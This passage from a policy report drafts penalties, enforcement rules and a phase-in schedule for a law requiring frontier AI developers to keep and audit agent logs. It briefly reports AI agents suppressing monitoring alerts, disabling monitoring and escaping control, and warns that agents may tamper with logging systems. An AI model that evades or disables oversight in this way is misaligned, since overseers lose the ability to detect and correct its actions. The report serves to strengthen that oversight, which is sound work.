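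The Commission moved faster on its own. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, four months before the first audits came out. It fined the company €120 million in December 2025.

The audits still did some good. Many found breaches of particular duties, and a platform that receives recommendations must explain within a month how it will carry them out or justify not doing so. Illinois asks its auditors for recommendations but doesn't require the developer to answer them. A frontier law should require a written answer within 30 days, with a date for each repair, and let the regulator's own inspectors return on that date to check whether the developer has made the repair.

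## Set penalties and decide who enforces them

An auditor's findings change little if a developer can ignore them at no cost. A logging law should treat six breaches separately, because they differ in the harm they do and in how easily a regulator notices them:

- **Late filing:** Alder's return, due on 15 April, arrives on 15 May.
- **Missing logs:** a network gateway records nothing for a month and nobody repairs it.
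- **Careless error:** a return lists three agents outside their permissions, but the logs show four.
- **Knowing falsehood:** an officer who has read the alert about run 8841 signs a return stating that there were none.
- **Deletion after an incident:** a manager wipes the records of run 8841 after the engineer opens the alert.
- **Refusal of access:** Alder won't let the auditor read the transcripts.

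California's penalty clause covers developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make a false statement or breach their own frameworks. It doesn't cover refusing access, and it covers a missing log only if the developer promised one in its framework. The clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but doesn't risk a civil penalty under this clause.

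A penalty for missing logs should not require proof that a person meant to lose them. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If one of Alder's agents switched off a log, perhaps no employee would have intended it. Intent should matter only for the heavier penalty for deliberate deletion.

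### What the maximum fines amount to

Suppose Alder has an annual turnover of $20 billion and files 30 days late. The table applies each law's maximum penalty to that breach. The California figure comes from National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), those for New York and Illinois from Latham & Watkins, and those for the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, from Rep. Trahan's office. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the figures for the AI Kill Switch Act. That Act doesn't require quarterly returns, so its row only shows what its daily rate would produce.

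| Law | Maximum penalty | Alder's maximum for filing 30 days late | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 0.005% or 0.015% |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | $30 million | 0.15% |
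| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order | $60 million | 0.3% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 3% |

The European Commission must consider how serious a breach is and how long it lasted, so it would be very unlikely to fine Alder $600 million for a late form. But it could fine a developer that much for hiding something important, and California could not.

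The California row treats the late return as one violation. SB 53 doesn't specify whether each day of delay is a separate violation. If a court counted each of the 30 days separately, Alder's maximum penalty would rise to $30 million, the same as under the FRONTIER Act.

Similar doubts arise over the content of a report and over repeated breaches. If Alder files a return that omits four incidents, a court might find one false statement or four. If Alder misses all four quarterly returns in a year and New York sues once, the maximum is $4 million if all four count as first violations, or $10 million if the last three count as later ones. A drafter can prevent these arguments:

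> Each day a breach continues is a separate violation, and so is each incident or record that a report omits. A violation counts as a "later violation" if it occurs after the developer receives written notice of an earlier one.

A fixed fine also takes a larger share of a smaller company's turnover. A fine of $30 million would be 6% of turnover for a developer with $500 million in sales. Setting the fine as a percentage of turnover avoids this, but would produce no fine for Birch, which has no sales. The EU's €15 million alternative is a crude way to cover such companies. A US law could instead apply the percentage to turnover or annual AI spending, whichever is higher.

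### Penalty times the chance of detection

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out a simple account of deterrence. A company that cares only about money compares what it gains from a breach with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught:

expected penalty = penalty × probability of detection

A modest fine is enough to deter late returns because they are almost certain to be noticed, but hidden breaches need much larger fines. Storing full logs would cost a developer like Alder roughly $2 million a year. If Alder has a 10% chance of being caught without full logs, the fine has to exceed $20 million to make logging cheaper. A $1 million fine wouldn't be enough even if detection were certain.

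The penalty for missing logs also has to exceed what Alder would gain by hiding their contents. Suppose a log proves that Alder failed to report a break-in, and Alder would owe $50 million in fines and damages if an inspector found the proof. If Alder keeps the log, an inspector has a 40% chance of finding the proof, so the expected cost is $20 million. If Alder destroys the log, it faces only the penalty for the missing record, so that penalty has to exceed $20 million.

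| Chance that the regulator notices the gap | Penalty needed to make destruction unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 90%, with hourly hashes and numbered events | Over $22 million |
| 10%, without them | Over $200 million |

Better protection of the logs can therefore partly replace a larger fine. But the regulator doesn't know how much the destroyed log would have cost Alder, since it can't read the log. Federal courts partly address this problem by letting a judge presume that electronic evidence was unfavourable if someone destroyed it intending to keep it from an opponent. A frontier law could extend this presumption to any missing log of a run involved in an incident, unless the developer shows that it lost the log through an honest failure. Alder's gateway outage of 19 February, which it disclosed in its quarterly return, would probably pass that test.

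The following ceilings are illustrative, but they rise with the gain from a breach and the difficulty of detecting it.

| Breach | Suggested maximum | Alder's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Late filing | 0.001% a day | $200,000 a day |
| Careless error | Nothing if corrected promptly, otherwise 0.05% | $10 million |
| Refusal of access | 0.05% a day | $10 million a day |
| Missing logs | 1% | $200 million |
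| Knowing falsehood | 2% | $400 million |
| Deliberate deletion after an incident | 4% | $800 million |

People who destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation already risk up to 20 years in prison. That threat matters because fines on the company may not deter a manager who wipes a log to save their own job.

### Unrecorded messages at financial firms

US financial regulators have imposed large penalties for missing records. Brokers and banks must keep messages about their business, but many employees, including senior ones, used WhatsApp or texts on personal phones. In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In September 2022 a group of Wall Street firms agreed to pay the two agencies about $1.8 billion. By late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and collected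 over $2 billion in penalties, and the two agencies' combined total had passed $3 billion.

Failing to keep the messages was enough for a penalty, and the regulators did not have to prove that the missing ones concealed fraud. A frontier AI regulator would need the same rule, because it often couldn't reconstruct what an agent did without the transcript.

The fines' deterrent effect is less clear. Firms tightened their policies and bought archiving software, but the SEC kept finding offenders for three years. Many of those cases involved messages sent before the first fines, so they don't show that the fines failed. The $200 million JPMorgan paid was also less than 0.2% of its 2021 revenue. In 2024, two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, urged the agency to adopt a more practical standard for firms that had made a reasonable effort. Their argument has some merit for AI logs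 too, since no system that writes billions of records a year will capture every event.

### Enforcement since January 2026

No case seeking penalties under SB 53 appears to be public. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first known allegation in February, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

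In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

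A dated approval record would help settle part of this dispute, because it could show whether OpenAI's staff adopted the narrower reading before they decided to release the model or only to justify the decision. The case also shows a weakness in penalising a developer for breaking its own framework, since a breach is harder to prove when the framework is vague.

The Hugging Face attack didn't lead to an SB 53 case either. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents.

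California Attorney General Rob Bonta instead relied on older laws. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to show that a business practice was unlawful.

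California is asking for $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation it proves. If the violations were 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if a court counted misleading statements to customers. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

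The suit may also include an example of refused access. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) that OpenAI had told the state about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, that they are not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had published detailed reports. A law that listed the records a developer must hand over and set a daily fine for withholding them would leave less room for this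 kind of dispute.

### Who should bring the case

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the California and Illinois frontier laws, although other agencies receive most of the reports. An emergency agency that notices a late report has to persuade the attorney general to sue. It would be quicker to let the agency that receives the reports charge small, fixed fees for lateness and refer all other violations to the attorney general.

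The larger penalties should go through a court. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, the accused has a right to a jury trial. A federal AI agency that used its own hearings to impose large fines for false statements would invite the same challenge. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by leaving its civil penalties for transparency breaches to the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who opt in. Including the states is wise, because a federal administration that dislikes the law could otherwise leave it unenforced.

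State attorneys general have shown an interest in overseeing AI developers. Pennsylvania joined 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI about the July breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta is building AI expertise in his office. Other states could share AI specialists, since few will have enough cases to employ their own.

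The Illinois Act doesn't allow private suits, but campaigners can sue under other laws, as four organisations did in November when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They requested an injunction in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), and private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under that law. Allowing anyone to sue over a missing log would help if officials did nothing. But it would also let competitors and curious people demand the archive, so a private right to sue is better suited to people who have suffered actual harm than to the public at large.

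### Correction orders and signatures

A regulator should be able to order a developer to repair its logging, search the affected runs again and correct its reports by a set date, because a fine doesn't restore a missing log. If the repair isn't finished by then, the regulator could bar the developer from running agents on any system that doesn't record them. A ban would cost Alder far more than a late-filing fee, and it would end on the day Alder fixed the fault.

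Officer certification makes a named person responsible for a return. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false one can face ten years in prison, or twenty if the act was wilful. A frontier law could adapt this:

> The chief executive and the officer responsible for safety shall certify that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe the return is accurate, and that the logging systems behind it worked throughout the period except as stated.

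Proving what an executive knew is difficult. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried for false certification, was acquitted in 2005 even though several of his finance chiefs had admitted to fraud. The main benefit of certification probably comes earlier, when the officer who has to sign asks the logging team for evidence. The officer's questions and the team's answers should be recorded, or the officer can later claim that everyone said the figures were fine.

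### Whistleblowers and self-reports

Employees can raise the chance of detecting violations at lower cost than inspectors can. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report safety risks or legal violations, requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, and entitles successful whistleblowers to attorneys' fees. The Illinois Act also requires monthly updates to whoever made the report. But it defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains storage and sees a manager delete a log might not qualify. A logging law should protect anyone who works on the systems, including contractors. A federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in a House committee since May 2025.

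Paying whistleblowers might also help. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A single California fine could never exceed that threshold, and even a $300,000 award, 30% of $1 million, would be a poor reward for someone who may be giving up a career and company shares.

Leniency gives a company a reason to report its own breaches. In September 2024 the SEC found that Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank, had failed to keep staff messages, but it imposed no penalty because the firm had reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem. A small discount would be less effective. If a breach carries a $10 million fine and has a 10% chance of discovery, staying silent costs $1 million on average, while confessing for half the fine costs $5 million. Confessing is cheaper only if the discount exceeds 90%.

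A frontier law could therefore waive the fine for a developer that reports before any regulator or journalist asks, preserves the logs and warns the victims. Anthropic might have qualified for a waiver for the breaches it found in July by rereading its transcripts. Google would not have qualified, because it confirmed its breaches only after a newspaper reported them. Nobody who lied or destroyed evidence should qualify, and victims should keep their right to sue.

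### Constitutional objections to compelled disclosure

Developers can challenge a reporting law under the First Amendment by arguing that it forces them to speak. In 2024 the federal appeals court covering California ruled in favour of two such challenges. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* it blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* it blocked a duty to assess how online services might expose children to harmful content. Those assessments were confidential, so sending a report only to the regulator doesn't settle the objection.

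The best reply is that both laws required opinions about controversial speech, while a log records times, addresses and commands. Courts give governments more room to require factual disclosures, particularly in advertising, but it is unsettled how far this extends to reports like Alder's. A count of agents that acted outside their permissions looks legally safer to require than a company's opinion of its catastrophic risk. If a court struck down the risk summaries, a well-drafted severability clause would keep the logging duty in force.

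Trade secrets raise a different problem, because the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without compensation. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged California's separate law on disclosing training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). Courts have sometimes accepted such arguments, as in 2002, when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), however, the Supreme Court found no taking where a company submitted data knowing that the government might disclose it. Confidential filing, with clear rules on later publication, gives developers much weaker grounds to object than immediate publication does.

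A corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination, so Alder could not withhold its logs on that ground. But it is protected against unreasonable searches. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand or face a criminal charge. The Court did so because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral person to review a demand before being punished for refusing it. The hotels hadn't challenged the duty to keep the registers.

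A logging law can provide that chance without letting a developer use the delay to destroy evidence:

> A developer may ask a judge to review a demand for records within five working days. Penalties for refusing access begin only if the judge upholds the demand. The developer must preserve every record demanded until the judge rules.

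## Phase the duties in

It is fair to fine a developer for a missing log only after the developer has had time to build a system to record it. Auditors and officials need time to prepare too. The duty to keep records should start before checks on those records, because an auditor can examine a log a year later, but nobody can recreate one that the company never kept.

### Four ways to stage a mandate

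Legislators can start some duties before others. Illinois, for example, will require incident reports a year before it requires audits. Phasing suits duties that depend on each other, since an auditor needs several months of records to examine. But a delay in an early stage can hold up all the later ones.

The duties can also start with the largest companies, which have more engineers and whose mistakes smaller companies can learn from. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so dividing them into groups saves the regulator little work. A smaller developer's agents may also be as capable as a large one's.

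Another approach is to impose every duty at once but delay the fines. Companies then practise on real reports, and officials find out which questions on the form make no sense. Some companies will treat the duties as optional until the fines begin, though. A grace period is reasonable for late forms and unintentional gaps, but not for lying or deleting evidence.

Finally, a duty can be set to start after a trigger, such as a test showing that a model can break into well-defended networks without help. Alder might have to save the full text of its agents' runs only after one of its models passed such a test. This matches the burden to the danger, but as with a capability test for coverage, Alder would have no transcripts from before the result.

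### The current schedules

| Regime | First duties | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026: all developer duties | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027: all developer duties | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027: incident reports, release reports, internal-use summaries and disclosure statements | 1 January 2028: frameworks and audits |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025: duties for new models | 2 August 2026: enforcement powers. 2 August 2027: duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
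| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026: duties | Fines no earlier than January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Within 180 days of enactment: federal rules and reporting channels | One year: frameworks, audits and registration. Verifiers one year after the first suitable licence |

Illinois requires developers to report incidents from 1 January 2027, though lawyers have disagreed about the date. Section 99 of the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly puts the whole Act into effect on that day. Section 10 delays only the framework and the audit until 2028, and the incident clause, section 15(c), has no date of its own. A summary in National Law Review (2026) instead gives 1 January 2028 for incident reports, release reports and whistleblower protections. A company that relied on the summary could miss a year of reports. Drafters can prevent this confusion by listing every start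 date in one table at the end of the Act.

Illinois also starts the audit duty on the same day as the framework duty. An auditor who arrived in January 2028 would find almost no history of compliance with the Illinois duty, though Alder could wait until later that year to hire one. The US House of Representatives bill has the same flaw, because it sets the same one-year deadline for publishing a framework and for hiring an auditor to check compliance with it.

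New York's duties all take effect at once, but the change is less abrupt because California has required large developers to publish frameworks since the start of 2026. California allowed only 94 days between the governor's signature and the start date, which was feasible partly because the leading companies had already written frameworks voluntarily.

In the EU, developers of new models had to comply with their duties for a year before the European Commission could fine them. South Korea's law sets safety requirements for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and the country's science ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, so suspending it makes little difference to a company of Alder's size.

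The logging duty should cover every model still in use, but only for events after the start date. Copying the EU's extra time for older models would be a mistake, because an agent running on a 2025 model can open a network connection as easily as one running on a newer model, and the two may share the same credential.

### How the federal bill's dates fit together

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue rules on the minimum contents of frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and what counts as a substantial change to a model. Each rule needs public notice and a comment period, and a new office would have to write them. The agency responsible for the federal cyber incident law took two years just to propose its rule. If the framework rule came out on day 340, developers would have 25 days to meet it, because their one-year deadline would not move.

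The bill sets no separate start date for incident reports. Developers must send them through a channel that the Under Secretary has 180 days to create, so a company with an incident on day 30 could argue that it had nowhere to send the report. Congress could fix this by naming an ordinary email address or office for the first six months.

Developers do not control when the verification duty starts. Very large developers must hire a verifier within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one "with capacity to accept an engagement". The duty never begins if no applicant qualifies. If one small firm qualifies, the year starts for every very large developer, even though that firm may have room for only one of them. If the first licence came a year after enactment, a developer could wait until month 24 to hire a verifier, and the verifier's first report might not arrive until month 30.

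A developer that first qualifies as large after the law is in force gets 90 days to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register. Illinois allows 90 days for the audit but no extra time for the framework. Ninety days is reasonable for writing documents but too long to wait for logging to start, because a newcomer with as many chips as Alder could train its first frontier model in 64 days.

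### Federal agencies and memorandum M-21-31

The US government has tried to phase in logging across its own agencies. In December 2020, officials learned that Russian intelligence had broken into several agencies' networks through tampered updates to SolarWinds software. President Biden ordered better logging the following May. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending, issued memorandum M-21-31 on 27 August 2021.

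The memorandum ranked log types by how critical they were and set four maturity levels. Agencies had 60 days to assess themselves and identify gaps, and then had to move up the levels within two years.

| Level | Logging requirements met | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | The most critical ones are missing or incomplete | None |
| EL1, basic | The most critical | 27 August 2022 |
| EL2, intermediate | The most critical and those of intermediate importance | 27 February 2023 |
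| EL3, advanced | All | 27 August 2023 |

Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search them quickly, and then for 18 months in cheaper, slower storage. They had to keep full copies of network traffic, which take up far more space, for only 72 hours. The basic level also required consistent timestamps, protection against tampering, and access for federal cyber investigators.

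Few agencies met the deadlines. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that, as of that August, three of 23 large civilian agencies had reached the advanced level and three were at the basic level. The other 17 were still at level zero, a year after the deadline for leaving it. Agencies blamed staff shortages and technical difficulties. The memorandum set no fines and came without dedicated funding.

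The count probably understates the agencies' progress, because an agency that met most but not all of the basic requirements stayed at level zero. Still, it shows that a schedule can fail even when the government regulates itself.

Suppliers were part of the problem. In June 2023 the State Department caught Chinese intruders in its Microsoft email because it had paid for more detailed logs than the standard service provided. In February 2024 Microsoft began supplying such logs to all federal agencies at no extra charge and raised the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. These changes helped agencies meet the memorandum's requirements, but they came two and a half years after it was issued.

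### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators needed nearly five months to publish a full explanation, partly because they had to assemble trading records from many systems. In July 2012, the SEC told the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. This single database would track every order for US shares and options from when a customer placed it until it was filled or cancelled.

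The exchanges and the SEC took until November 2016 to settle on a plan. It brought in the exchanges first, then firms by size.

| Who reports | Planned start | Actual start |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges and FINRA | November 2017 | November 2018, with parts of the system unfinished |
| Large brokers | November 2018 | June 2020, beginning with shares |
| Small brokers | November 2019 | June 2020 for some, December 2021 for the rest |

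The exchanges had hired Thesys to build the database. The SEC refused to postpone the first deadline, but the database was not ready and the exchanges missed it. In 2019 they replaced Thesys with FINRA. The pandemic then added another two months of delay. In 2020 the SEC tried a financial incentive, reducing what the exchanges could recover from brokers if they missed four further milestones. The last deadline for full customer information came in May 2024, almost 12 years after the original rule.

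The central database also cost more to run than planned. The approved plan estimated roughly $37 million to $55 million a year, but the 2025 budget was about $250 million. One reason was that the system had to handle several hundred billion records a day, while its designers had expected about 58 billion. Reporting by the firms cost far more than the database did. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the total cost to the industry would be $2.4 billion to set up and $1.7 billion a year after that.

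Legislators should decide what personal data a system will hold, and who will pay for it, before anyone starts building. Leaving these questions open caused problems for the SEC's system. In February 2025, less than a year after the final customer-data deadline, the SEC let firms stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers because storing that information centrally was a security risk. That July, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for dividing the system's costs.

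### What carries over to AI developers

The best idea in M-21-31 is to require the most critical logs first. For a frontier developer, those logs cover outside connections, credentials, model weights and changes to safeguards. A regulator should avoid the memo's all-or-nothing levels and record separately whether Alder logs each kind of event, so that one missing kind doesn't hide progress on the other six.

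The SEC's experience with the Consolidated Audit Trail is a strong argument against a central database. Alder can keep its own logs and file only hashes with the regulator, so its start date doesn't depend on a government contractor. The SEC's experience also suggests that refusing to move a date achieves little if there is no fallback when the date passes.

Neither case shows that AI developers need years to comply. The memorandum applied to agencies with many old systems and too few security staff, and the audit trail had to connect around 1,800 brokers. A mandate for frontier AI might cover ten companies, which employ some of the world's best-paid engineers and wrote much of their software recently.

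The format of a broker's share order changes slowly, but the ways AI agents act change with each generation of models. A list of events to log that seems complete at enactment may have a serious gap a year later, just as a list written in 2024 might have omitted messages between agents. An agent may also interfere with the logging system while engineers are still building it. For both reasons, an AI mandate needs more frequent reviews than the older mandates had.

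### What an 18-month delay means

METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it grows over an 18-month phase-in by a factor of

2^(18 ÷ 4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

If a model can manage a 16-hour task now, its successor would be able to manage one of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. Officials would then be applying rules written for overnight tasks to projects that take a person two months.

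The four-month figure comes from several readings of METR's data, and the choice of reading makes a large difference. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic wrote in June of a doubling "roughly every four months". METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while the trend from 2019 to 2025 was closer to seven months.

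| Length of phase-in | Growth if doubling takes 89 days | 4 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 17-fold | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | 71-fold | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months | 295-fold | 64-fold | 11-fold |

These figures come mostly from software tasks that a program can score. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody can confirm that the best models are still on the trend. A correction in March 2026 also lowered some recent values by up to 20%. A 23-fold increase in task length doesn't mean a 23-fold increase in danger, because models still fail about half the tasks at the measured length and safeguards may improve in the meantime.

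Even on the slowest column's figures, models would change a good deal during a long phase-in. The attack on Hugging Face, the access to Australia's Medicare portal and the breaches in Anthropic's and Google's tests all happened between January and July 2026. A law enacted that January but taking effect 18 months later would have applied to none of them.

### How long preparation takes

Developers could start preserving records almost immediately, because they already create many of them. Anthropic still had the old transcripts that it searched in the summer of 2026. Preservation mostly means switching off automatic deletion and paying for storage. It takes longer to give each run an identifier that every system copies and to synchronise all the clocks, because many separate systems have to change. Six months seems a fair estimate for a well-funded company, but there is little public evidence.

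Auditors need more time. Illinois allowed about 18 months between signing its law and the first audits, and Morrison Foerster advises developers to identify possible auditors before the audits begin. An auditor could use that time to hire specialists and practise on sample logs. But extra time won't produce independent firms if all the experts already work for the developers.

New York offers the best evidence on how long an agency needs to prepare. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but the new office that administers it didn't get its first full-time employee until September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Department of Financial Services staff had been preparing in the meantime. The state had opened its registration portal by mid-November, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17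 November, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The department's guidance already sets quarterly filing deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

So an existing department can set up a form and publish deadlines within a year. It is less clear whether the state will have enough people to read what companies submit. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff but hasn't announced the office's final size, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will help review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

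Regulators need funding before the duties take effect. The Illinois General Assembly lets its agency charge large developers for the estimated cost of administering the Act in the current year, plus any deficit from earlier years. That probably allows the agency to spend first and recover the money later. The federal bill's fees would cover only the cost of registration, which starts after a year, so Congress would have to fund writing the rules separately.

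Starting too fast also carries risks. If each developer hurriedly invents its own log format, the regulator may be unable to compare the logs and have to order expensive changes. A hastily built archive of transcripts could also be easy to steal. These are good reasons to delay the common format and any transfer of records, but not to let companies keep deleting evidence.

### A 24-month schedule

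The schedule below is in months from enactment. Each stage has an entry test of whether people are ready, a sign that would show it is failing, and a review date.

| Start | Duty | Entry test | Sign of failure | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, with registration by month 2 | Preserve existing records; register with the regulator | The regulator has a working address and a one-page form | A developer can't list the systems that hold its records, or one of them is still deleting | Month 3 |
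| Month 3 | Report incidents | Each developer sends a practice notice at night, and an official answers within an hour | The regulator first learns of an incident from a victim or a journalist | Month 9 |
| Month 6 | Keep the minimum log set and lodge hourly hashes | Each developer traces three outside addresses to the right runs within 24 hours | Three or more of 59 planted test actions are missing from the log | Month 12 |
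| Month 12 | File quarterly returns | Each developer has filed a practice return in the common form | More than one in ten of the figures that officials check disagrees with the logs | Month 18 |
| Month 18, with full penalties from month 24 | Undergo audits | The register has enough independent auditors for every developer | Audits find no faults at developers whose incidents show that faults exist | Month 30 |

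Preservation needs no new technology, so it can start on the day the law passes:

> From the date of enactment, a developer shall not delete any agent transcript, evaluation result, approval, security alert, training record or access log that it holds or later creates, until the retention period for that record begins to apply.

This freeze should not cover customers' conversations, which need the narrower rules for private data. A developer legally required to delete something sooner could ask the regulator for an exception.

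The minimum log set at month 6 would record when runs start and stop, outside connections, use of credentials, access to weights, changes to safeguards, alerts, and failures of the logging system. Developers would add every other tool call and every message between agents by month 12. Until then, an investigator who needed those details would have to rely on the preserved transcripts, which are useful but harder to search.

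The first return, due 15 days after month 12 ends, would cover months 10 to 12. The practice return would cover the previous three months, with no penalty for errors. It should reveal disagreements about units before the first return is due.

Auditors would start at month 18, examine the first 12 months of logs, which begin in month 7, and report by month 24. This avoids the mistake in the Illinois and federal timetables because auditors would start with a full year of evidence.

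Penalties would start in two steps. A developer that knowingly made false statements, deliberately deleted records, refused access or hid an incident would face the full penalty as soon as the relevant duty began. For late forms and honest gaps, the regulator would issue only correction orders until month 24. A developer that ignored a correction order would lose this protection.

If the four-month doubling estimate is right, models would be able to complete tasks 1.7 times as long as they can now when incident reports begin, 2.8 times as long when the minimum log set takes effect, 8 times as long when the returns begin and 23 times as long when the audits begin. Waiting 18 months for audits is acceptable only because the records would already exist.

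If Congress had enacted this schedule on 1 January 2026, the preservation duty would have protected the early messages between OpenAI's agents, which the company may have lost. Incident reporting would have begun on 1 April, in time to cover the 27 June alert about the message board. The requirement to keep the minimum log set would have started on 1 July, ten days before the attack. Under the 179-day interval Illinois chose, incident reporting would have begun on 29 June, two days after the alert.

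### Stopping the schedule from slipping

Entry tests could become an excuse for delay. A developer might fail its tracing test on purpose, or an agency that disliked the law might never open its form. The law should limit how far a date can move:

> The regulator may postpone the start of a duty once, by no more than 90 days, if it publishes the entry test that failed and the steps it will take. It may not postpone the preservation duty. A developer's own failure to prepare does not postpone any duty.

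If the regulator still isn't ready after 90 days, the duty should begin anyway in a simpler form. Developers could send incident notices by email. If there are too few auditors, the regulator's inspectors could check a random sample of logs at each company. Full audits could follow as more audit firms join the register.

A trigger could also bring dates forward. If Alder's agents broke into another organisation's systems, or an evaluation showed that a new model could do so without help, Alder would have 60 days to begin every remaining duty. That might tempt Alder to hide an incident or to test its models less thoroughly. The full penalty for hiding incidents helps deter concealment, but the regulator would need the power to order its own test to address weak testing.

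Companies that became frontier developers later would follow a shorter schedule. They would preserve records and report incidents from the first day of training, and would have 90 days to build the minimum log set. By then other developers would have working systems to copy, and some of the engineers who built them would probably be available to hire.
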